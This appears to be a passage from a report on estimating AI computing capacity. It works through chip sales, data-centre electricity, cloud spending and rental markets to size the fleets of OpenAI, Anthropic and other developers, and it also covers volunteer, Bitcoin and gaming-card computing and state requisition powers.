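AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) made a rougher estimate for a much wider range of hardware. It counted graphics chips of every kind, including those in gaming computers and laptops, as well as Google's TPUs. Its best guess was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21.

AI Impacts multiplied annual spending on GPUs, taken from market research reports, by the performance a dollar bought each year. It then reduced each year's total to account for failed chips. For its best guess, it assumed that GPUs last six years on average, and for its low estimate, three years. For its high estimate, it assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still worked. AI Impacts called these lifespans highly speculative. It also couldn't see how the market researchers had reached their figures, because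 the full reports were behind paywalls.

TPUs added less than 1% to the total. Google had disclosed the computing power of only one site, in Oklahoma, at 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. AI Impacts assumed that all seven Google data centres with TPUs had the same number of chips, with some of the chips older and slower, and estimated their combined computing power at 2.93 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's 20 million H100e amount to about 4 × 10^22 operations per second. This is ten times AI Impacts' best guess, but the difference doesn't measure growth in the world's computing power, because AI Impacts used 32-bit performance for GPUs and the H100e uses 8-bit performance. An H100 peaks at 67 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, so matching AI Impacts' figure at that precision would take 59 million H100s. At 8 bits, it would take 2 million. Companies had sold far fewer than 59 million AI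 chips by early 2023, so most of the capacity that AI Impacts counted must have been in consumer devices, which no company could have assembled into one machine.

AI Impacts checked its result against PaLM, a Google language model whose training took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP over 64 days. The training used about 0.01% of the estimated world capacity, which AI Impacts considered plausible. The check is weak, because a world total ten times smaller would have given 0.1%, which would have seemed just as plausible. In 2024 AI Impacts added a note that its figures probably reflected maximum rather than typical performance.

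### Unallocated, idle and uncounted chips

The category "Other" is the largest gap in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's AI computing power belongs to owners for whom it has no full breakdown. Nvidia said "sovereign AI", its term for projects backed by governments outside the US, made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. But companies seem to own most of these projects, so that share doesn't show how much computing power governments control. An actor that bought 100,000 chips through a little-known cloud company would not stand out in "Other", which holds the equivalent of over 3 million H100 chips.

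Resale can change who owns chips without changing the world total. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers and estimates who the final customers are from purchase orders and other records. Those records may not show what happens after a server is delivered, such as smuggling. Epoch AI lists its estimate of smuggled chips separately and assumes that none came from the largest US buyers, so they would reduce the number left for other owners. When estimating the most chips an unlisted actor could have, resale is a reason not to subtract a company's past purchases without evidence that the company still has the chips.

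Many of the chips sold are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when its immediate customer takes delivery, and if that customer is a server manufacturer, the chips still have to go into servers and then into a data centre. CoreWeave said in early 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it was bringing some new chips into use within weeks. Assuming a three-month delay throughout 2025 would therefore underestimate CoreWeave's running capacity at the end of the year.

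The totals also leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not sold. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If this consisted entirely of finished Blackwell chips at about $43,000 each, it would amount to around 1.2 million H100e. The true number could be higher, because companies usually value inventory at production cost rather than selling price, or lower, because inventory includes materials and unfinished products. An upper bound on the computing power an actor could quickly acquire should allow for this stock.

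Epoch AI's total is too high in one respect, because it includes chips that have failed or gone out of use. The effect is probably small, because the stock of computing power roughly tripled during 2025, so most of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If a tenth of the chips sold before 2025 had gone out of use, the total would fall by only about 3%. Including retired chips is safer when estimating an upper bound.

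Epoch AI's count omits some AI chips altogether, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, and chips from Intel and smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, though most of them are probably much slower than an H100. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on most of these companies as limited. If they made up exactly 10%, the estimated total sold by the end of 2025 would rise from 20 million H100e to about 22 million.

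Component supplies can help check a chip count for a larger omission. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* uses chip sales to estimate the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make the chips. If suppliers produced far more of these than the known chips required, someone might be making AI chips that the count missed, but if they produced too little to make the known chips, the count would be too high.

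The accuracy of the ownership figures also depends on the research available to Epoch AI. Firms such as Omdia sell their detailed estimates, and Epoch AI relies on the parts that become public. It often can't check how an analyst arrived at a number. For instance, Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales in 2024 was much lower than Epoch AI's, possibly because it covered only part of the year, so Epoch AI used the proportions between customers instead of the totals. Epoch AI relies on Omdia alone for its 2024 Oracle figure and for its estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chips that year. For 2025, it assumes a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share of AMD's comparable chips.

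## Estimating from electricity, and checking against spending

Chip sales and ownership data are little help with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the cloud companies whose chips they rent rarely disclose which customer uses them. Electricity offers another route. A running chip draws power whoever owns it, and the substations, generators and cooling equipment around it are hard to hide. The calculation has two steps:

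number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip.

IT power here is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. The figure per chip has to include a share of the power used by the rest of the server and by IT equipment outside it. A standard H100 server needs 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-centre estimates, adds 14% for the other IT equipment, for a total of about 1,453 watts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s.

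The same power supports much more computing with newer chips. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's models of AI developers.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 watts | 0.66 | 75,000 |
| Google's TPUs since v5, on average | – | – | 101,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 121,000 |

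An estimator who knows a site's power but not its chips could be wrong about its computing power by a factor of about 1.8. For an upper bound, the estimator should assume the most efficient chip on sale at the time. For a best estimate, Epoch AI assumes that a new site contains the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

Many published power figures cover the whole building, so the estimator must first convert them to IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts whole-building power at about 1.3 times IT power in a typical case. Epoch AI's default ratio is 1.2 for hyperscalers, whose cooling tends to be more efficient, and 1.4 for everyone else. Mistaking one figure for the other therefore causes an error of 20–40%.

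### Reading a site's power from outside

Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

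Almost all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

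That match is unusually good. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for a site, such as one based on a known number of chips, its cooling estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same sites, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

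Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits provide a separate check. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs a permit listing their number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to support the whole site at its peak, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. A permit also describes a plan, which the owner may change. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including the substations, the cooling equipment, the gas turbines and the reported number of chips. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

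Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, is harder to measure because its buildings have no obvious cooling units outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead estimates when each building started running, based on finished generators and a rule of thumb that a building starts about five months after its roof is complete. By this estimate, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, with 398 megawatts of IT power, or about 57 megawatts each.

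At 871 watts per chip, 398 megawatts would support about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported in October that the seven buildings held nearly 500,000. The two figures agree to within about 10%, but the check may not be fully independent because Epoch AI derived the 871 watts from its own research on data centres.

Four more buildings were running by late December, which brought the campus to 626 megawatts. The rest of the calculation is

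626 million watts ÷ 871 watts ≈ 719,000 chips

719,000 × 0.656 ≈ 471,000 H100e.

The date a building starts running can matter more than its power. Five other buildings had unfinished generators in February 2026, and Epoch AI counts them only from March, when the total rises to 686,000 H100e. If they were already running in December, Epoch AI's year-end figure of 471,000 would be about 31% too low. Other analysts date the campus differently. datacenterrichness notes in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch AI lists Project Rainier as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

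Outsiders have a hard time settling such disagreements. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method gives little detail on how to analyse the images.

Adding up an actor's known sites gives only a lower bound on its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centres covered 46% of the AI computing power running worldwide in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Small sites are the easiest to miss, and the tenant of a known site is often secret.

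### OpenAI's computing power from its electricity

OpenAI has published its total power capacity, so there is no need to add up its sites. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. The post doesn't specify whether these are year-end values or averages, but an OpenAI chart reproduced by Epoch AI shows them as year-end values. The difference is large for a company growing this fast. If 1.9 gigawatts had been the average for 2025 and capacity tripled steadily over the year, OpenAI would have ended the year with about 3.1.

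Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts to H100e as follows:

| Quantity | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 megawatts | – |
| Rounding | 0 | −34 to +34 megawatts |
| Multiplier in case the figure covers whole buildings | 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Multiplier for other errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| **IT power** | 1,950 megawatts | 1,441–2,291 megawatts |
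| Delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters |
| Multiplier for IT equipment outside the servers | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 |
| **OpenAI's computing power** | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million H100e |

The first multiplier covers the possibility that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, in which case it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7. It thinks the figure more likely covers IT power alone, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because including cooling would give OpenAI only a little over a million H100e, which seems surprisingly low. The second reason is weaker because it relies on an expectation about the answer.

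The delay affects which chips OpenAI had. Almost all the chips OpenAI used in 2025 were Nvidia's, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. Nvidia began selling its more efficient Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If the delay was longer, fewer Blackwell chips were running by December 2025, so the same electricity supported less computing.

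A calculation by hand gives a similar result. Epoch AI's model implies about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip in OpenAI's fleet. With that mix, 1,950 megawatts would run about 680,000 Hopper chips and 460,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.84 million H100e in total. Epoch AI's median is about 5% lower, partly because its full model includes older A100 chips, which do less computing per watt.

### The same estimate from cloud spending

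OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The estimator can't simply divide the 2025 total by a year's rent, because that gives the average fleet over the year, and OpenAI had far more chips in December than in January. The total first has to become an annual rate at the end of the year. If spending grows steadily by a factor g each year,

year-end rate = annual total × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g).

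Here g is 16.3 ÷ 6.8, or about 2.4, so the year-end rate is 1.5 times the annual total, about $24.4 billion. Using a range of rental prices and growth patterns, Epoch AI obtained a median of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. With steady growth, a price of $1.70 per H100e-hour reproduces the median. Using the annual total of $16.3 billion at that price, instead of the year-end rate, would have given only 1.1 million.

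The estimates for the end of 2025 are only 6% apart, but the same methods differ by 32% for the end of 2024:

| Date | From electricity (H100e) | From spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

If spending grew steadily, the rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion a year, which gives the 506,000 at a price of $2.30 an hour. The estimate would fall to 384,000 if OpenAI paid about $3 an hour, or if its spending rate was closer to $7.7 billion a year, with more of the growth coming later in 2025. Rounding also matters more for 2024, since an error of 50 megawatts is 8% of 0.6 gigawatts but under 3% of 1.9 gigawatts.

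To judge whether a difference like this is a problem, it helps to compare it with the width of the ranges. A 90% range spans about 3.29 standard deviations, so on a logarithmic scale the spread of an estimate is

s = ln(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ 3.29.

For two estimates A and B with independent errors, the gap between them, measured in standard deviations, is

gap = ln(A ÷ B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²).

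The spreads for the end of 2024 are 0.17 and 0.29, and the gap is 0.8. A gap this large is common by chance. A gap of more than 2 would suggest that at least one route has a mistake or that its range is too narrow.

### How much the agreement is worth

The two methods' estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 6%, much less than either method's uncertainty would suggest, so some of the agreement must be luck. The 32% difference a year earlier is a better guide to how far apart the two methods usually are.

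The methods also share assumptions, which their agreement can't confirm. Both probably leave out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. If those machines belong in the total, both estimates would be too low and still agree. Both also rate each chip by its theoretical peak at 8-bit precision, so neither measures how much useful work OpenAI gets from its chips.

The agreement is more informative about errors that affect only one method. Whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling affects only the electricity estimate, and the rental price affects only the spending estimate. If the power figure covered whole buildings, at 1.4 times IT power, the hand calculation would give about 1.3 million H100e. The spending estimate of 1.64 million is some evidence against that reading, but doesn't rule it out, because its range extends down to 1.14 million.

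Nvidia's annual report adds weak support for Epoch AI's estimate. It says that an "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue through its cloud purchases. Epoch AI's estimate would give OpenAI the use of about 13% of all the AI computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share fits the description, but many other figures would too.

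### Anthropic, where power and spending disagree

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. The best-known figure is an estimate OpenAI gave its investors in April 2026, which put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). That is about 74% of OpenAI's own 1.9 gigawatts. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent.

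One of several explanations Epoch AI suggests is that Anthropic grew mostly late in the year, so its spending for the whole of 2025 understates its fleet in December. Anthropic's IPO filing later made it possible to test this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the filing puts 2025 spending on computing and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, which raises the ratio to 45%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.33 billion for the first half of that year, which leaves $5 billion for the second.

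The filing also shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Its revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and Tom's Hardware reports that it earned $2.08 for each dollar spent on computing in that quarter. It therefore spent about $5.6 billion from April to June and $3.4 billion from January to March. Its annual spending rate was $10 billion in the second half of 2025 and about $13.5 billion in early 2026, so a reasonable figure for the end of December is $12 billion. This is 49% of OpenAI's estimated $24.4 billion, so growth late in the year explains only a small part of the difference between 42% and 74%.

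In Epoch AI's models, Anthropic's fleet provides only about 3% less computing per megawatt than OpenAI's, at 865 H100e compared with about 890. This lower efficiency could also make Anthropic's chips rent for less per megawatt, but only slightly.

Cheaper chips could explain much more. For both ratios to be right, Anthropic would have to pay about a third less than OpenAI for each megawatt. More than half its capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2, and it also rented Google's TPUs. The prices of these chips don't include Nvidia's profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200. Amazon and Google may not pass all of this saving on to a customer, but a discount of a third is plausible.

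The two companies also count their spending differently. Anthropic pays for the machines on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run its models for their own customers, and these make up roughly 10% of its computing power. OpenAI's spending probably excludes the equivalent machines at Microsoft. Removing them from Anthropic's spending would lower its share further, so this difference can't explain why the share is so low.

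The 1.4 gigawatts may also include cooling. If so, Anthropic's IT power was about 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, or 53–61% of OpenAI's, assuming OpenAI's figure is IT power. That is much closer to the 49% estimated from spending, and a modest discount on chips would explain the remaining gap.

A rival's figure deserves less weight than a company's own, and OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Quartz (2026) reports that both companies were moving toward stock market launches, and that OpenAI was arguing to investors that it had a lasting lead in computing. If OpenAI did understate Anthropic's capacity, the true ratio was above 74%, which makes the conflict with spending worse. Bias is therefore a poor explanation for the conflict, although OpenAI could still have made an honest mistake. When reporters asked Anthropic for comment, it pointed them to a statement about a new supply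 agreement.

Evidence from individual sites supports a fairly large fleet. Anthropic uses 471,000 H100e at Project Rainier and probably also uses an Amazon site in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts that site at 214,000 H100e but describes Anthropic's use of it as speculative. The two sites total about 685,000 H100e. At $2 per H100e-hour, $12 billion a year would rent about the same number, leaving nothing for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere. Either Anthropic paid less than $2, or it wasn't using all of both sites.

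Long rental contracts for Nvidia chips cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis surveys cited by Epoch AI. At those prices, $12 billion a year rents 860,000 to 1.05 million H100e. Epoch AI's median, based mainly on OpenAI's figure, is 1.19 million:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e.

This would mean Anthropic paid about $1.15 an hour, which is believable for a fleet of mostly cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 90% range, 842,000 to 1.72 million, includes almost all the results from spending. The conflict between the 74% and 42% ratios affects the estimate of Anthropic's fleet less than it appears to. Since most of the spending results are below the median, about 1.1 million is probably a slightly better central estimate.

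Anthropic's growth is harder to judge because Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024 and instead estimated 209,000 H100e from spending. The estimate for a year later, 1.19 million, is 5.7 times as high, but some of that increase could come from the change of method. Anthropic's annual spending rate rose about 3.4 times over the same period, from $3.6 billion to $12 billion. The rest of the apparent growth depends on a fall in price from $1.95 to $1.15 per H100e-hour.

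### Comparing five AI developers

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the company formerly called xAI.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and DeepMind's share of them |
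| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and the laboratory's share of them |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its two large sites |

The ranges are widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta, because the estimator has to work out each laboratory's share of its parent company's computing power. Google said about half its AI computing served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the total. It says both percentages require significant guesswork. It assumes that Meta's laboratory had 52% of the company's running chips, and that the rest did work such as recommending posts and advertisements.

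The OpenAI and DeepMind ranges overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't show which of them had more computing power. If we treat the ranges as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with independent errors, the chance that OpenAI was ahead is about 60%.

One company can still be likely to have had more than another when their ranges overlap. The ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap from 1.25 to 1.72 million, but the same calculation gives OpenAI a 92% chance of having been ahead. Anthropic would have had more only if it was near the top of its range while OpenAI was near the bottom of its own.

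Shared errors can change these probabilities. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on power figures from OpenAI. If those figures include cooling, both estimates are too high by a similar proportion and their order stays the same. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because of evidence other than the ranges, such as OpenAI having raised about 50% more money in 2025.

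A narrow range can leave out plausible values. Epoch AI's detailed documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000 H100e with a range of 587,000 to 787,000, compared with 551,000 to 700,000 in the table. It allows a one-in-three chance that some of the next group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was already running. The median is only 3% higher than the table's, but the top of the range is 12% higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that its ranges involve some guesswork, so it wouldn't be very surprising if a company's actual computing power fell just outside its range.

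### Combining routes into one range

Before combining estimates, the estimator has to make sure that they cover the same machines, at the same date, in the same unit. For example, OpenAI's annual spending has to be converted to a year-end rate before it can be compared with the company's year-end power. It would also be a mistake to average bounds with estimates. If Anthropic uses the whole Project Rainier campus, the 471,000 H100e there is a lower bound on Anthropic's total, so it can only rule out lower totals.

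If two estimates have independent errors, the more precise one should count for more. The usual method is to average their logarithms, giving each a weight of 1/s². The spread of the result is

s = 1 ÷ √(1/s_A² + 1/s_B²).

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the estimate from electricity has a spread of 0.17 and the estimate from spending has a spread of 0.23. Combining them gives 1.70 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 2.13 million. This range is narrower than that of either estimate alone.

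If the two estimates shared all their errors, the second would add no information, and the range should stay as wide as that of the better one, 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's case is in between, because the uncertainties in a chip's rental price and power draw are separate, but both estimates share the uncertainty about which chips belong to the fleet. The wider range is safer, and the two ranges differ little here. Epoch AI likewise relies on the power estimate alone and uses spending as a check.

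When estimates conflict, the first step is to check for differences in definitions or dates, as with Anthropic's annual spending. If part of the conflict remains unexplained, the combined range should cover both estimates, which for Anthropic gives roughly 0.8 to 1.7 million H100e. The weighted average would instead narrow the range, however far apart the two estimates are.

Any uncertainty that all the routes share has to be added at the end. For OpenAI, the largest shared uncertainty is whether to count Microsoft's machines. The range should stay at 1.25 to 2.19 million without them, but its top should rise by a quarter, to about 2.7 million, if they are included.

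## Computing power that can be rented, pooled or requisitioned

An actor could use more computing power next month than it uses today by renting chips from cloud companies, recruiting volunteers or buying gaming hardware in bulk. A state could also take over private data centres. Renting and requisition only move AI chips from one user to another, so neither can give an actor more than the world total of about 20 million H100e. Gaming cards and volunteers' computers are mostly outside that total, so an estimator has to count them separately.

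### Renting on long contracts and at short notice

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were 11% of the total if 16 million H100e were running, and 14.5% if only 12 million were. In theory, OpenAI could therefore have had seven to nine times as much computing power using only chips that were already running.

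Its room to expand was much smaller, because cloud companies had already committed much of the rest under long contracts. A rich actor can sometimes buy out another user, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. That deal also includes part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

The room also shrinks if the largest users grow faster than the industry:

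future share = current share × (actor's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^years.

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their fleets each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

How much an actor can rent depends on how long it can wait and how long it will commit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that AI laboratories reserve the largest clusters for four or five years, often 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. Those sizes correspond to about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 60,000 to 120,000 H100e. Smaller laboratories mostly sign for one to three years. Customers who want machines for less than three months often get whatever is left over.

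In early 2026 there was almost no spare computing power to rent. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Rents were still rising in October, according to investor figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so the shortage had probably not eased.

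A posted price doesn't show that machines are available. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a price list can look normal when every machine is busy. Records of availability are better evidence. For example, the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has "Sold Out" entries for H100s from February to April 2026.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes limits on one kind of short-notice rental. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve a block of up to 64 servers, starting anywhere from 30 minutes to eight weeks ahead. All the accounts in one organisation can together have at most 256 servers on a given date. A block of 64 servers can contain 512 GPUs, and AWS allows reservations of up to six months. The most GPUs one organisation could reserve this way is

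256 servers × 8 GPUs = 2,048 GPUs,

or about 5,000 H100e if they are all Blackwell chips. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, these would perform the 10^25 operations in the EU's threshold in about 57 days. AWS places servers close together only within a block, so training one model on all four blocks might take longer. The limit also doesn't mean that AWS has that many servers free, and an actor could exceed it by using several cloud companies or negotiating a private contract.

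| Source of rented computing | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks, if servers are free | Up to 5,000 H100e |
| One contract for 50–100 megawatts | 60,000–120,000 H100e |
| All of Colossus 1 | 300,000 H100e |
| Everything running at the end of 2025 that OpenAI wasn't using | 10–14 million H100e |

For an actor that needs machines within days, thousands of H100e is a more realistic estimate than hundreds of thousands, unless a supplier has a large idle cluster. The last row is an upper bound that no renter is likely to approach.

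An actor can also rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy. The United States bans sales of Nvidia's B300 to China, but Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If these were all B300s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

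### Volunteers' computers

Folding@home simulates how proteins move by dividing the work into small simulations that volunteers run on their own computers. When it began studying the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter et al., 2021) estimates that the project's computing power peaked at 1.01 exaFLOP/s.

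Zimmerman and colleagues estimated this figure by counting the devices that took part during a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and assuming a deliberately low speed for each. Nobody could measure the total rate directly, because volunteers' machines contact the project's servers only when they start or finish a piece of work.

The length of the window matters because volunteers come and go. If the number of machines running at once is steady,

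machines counted = machines running at once × (1 + window ÷ average stay).

If machines stayed for ten days on average, counting every machine seen in a three-day window would give 1.3 times the number running at once, and a 50-day window would give six times that number. Folding@home's website, which uses a longer window than the study did, showed 2.43 exaFLOP/s on 12 April 2020.

Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at five times that of Summit, then first on the TOP500, and above that of the top 100 supercomputers combined. All 500 machines on the November 2019 list had a combined HPL score of about 1.65 exaFLOP/s. But Summit's peak of 200 petaFLOP/s is for 64-bit numbers, while Folding@home's is probably mostly for 32-bit, since older gaming cards are much slower at 64 bits. Summit's 32-bit peak was about 430 petaFLOP/s, so Folding@home's was probably a little over twice as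 high. About 15,000 H100s would match Folding@home's 32-bit peak.

Even this unusually successful appeal reached only a small part of the hardware people own. AI Impacts' best guess for the combined computing power of all the world's GPUs in early 2023 was almost 4,000 times Folding@home's peak. The total number of privately owned computers is therefore a very loose upper bound on what volunteers would supply. An actor that uses other people's machines unlawfully also gets scattered, unreliable hardware, and faces the same limits on what it can compute as a volunteer project.

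### Bitcoin's hash rate

In 2025 the Bitcoin network passed 10^21 hashes per second. A hash is the output of a fixed scrambling calculation, which Bitcoin miners repeat until one of them gets an output that meets the network's conditions. Each hash takes roughly 5,000 simple integer operations, so the network was performing about 5 × 10^24 operations per second. That is over 100 times the combined peak 8-bit performance of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

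Bitcoin mining chips can't help train an AI model or simulate the weather, because their circuits perform only one calculation. They can't search for DES keys either, because DES uses a different calculation. Converting Bitcoin's hash rate into FLOP/s therefore gives a very large number that doesn't measure the computing power available for other work.

The hash rate is more useful as a guide to what an industry could build for another fixed calculation. An industry whose chips tested 10^21 cipher keys per second could try every 80-bit key in 20 minutes, though 128-bit keys would still be out of reach.

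An AI developer could reuse a mining site's electricity supply more easily than its chips. Mining at 10^21 hashes per second requires 20 gigawatts if the machines use 20 joules per trillion hashes. Allowing for cooling, that much electricity could power Blackwell chips totalling very roughly 20 million H100e, if someone could buy the chips and refit the buildings.

### Gaming cards bought in bulk

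According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. The comparison uses theoretical peaks for 8-bit whole numbers, so

H100e = number of high-end gaming cards × 0.33.

Baker and colleagues use this to explain why rules on AI work that needs only tens of AI chips would be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to make sure nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. Their proposals cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

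Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.33 H100e each, a million cards would add 330,000 H100e, although the models vary in speed. An estimator who counted only data-centre chips could miss most of this computing power.

Gaming cards can also make an upper bound based on money too low. At $2,000 per card, an H100e costs about $6,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100, so a bound based on the H100's price would be about four times too low. A bound based on electricity is safer. Gaming cards that draw 450 watts each need about 1,350 watts per H100e before counting the rest of the computer, while an H100 needs about 1,450 watts including its server and other IT equipment.

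The cheaper cards have less memory and slower connections. *FusionAI* (2023), a proposal for training language models on consumer GPUs, lists 24 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's RTX 4090, compared with 80 for a standard H100. Nvidia can export a newer workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the B300 has about 3.4 times that card's memory and 5.7 times its memory speed, as well as NVLink, a fast connection between chips that the RTX Pro 5500 lacks. Most of the cards Chinese companies have been buying are mainly useful for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before a model starts to answer.

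Supply limits bulk buying too. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, but Nvidia can reportedly make at most about 3 million in 2027.

### Taking over private data centres

Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An order for cloud computing could therefore give the government first use of a data centre it does not own. Congress has to renew these powers periodically, so an estimator should check that they are in force on the date being estimated.

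China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows more direct seizure. During a mobilisation, the state can requisition property from organisations and individuals if its own reserves are insufficient. Owners must comply, and the law provides for compensation.

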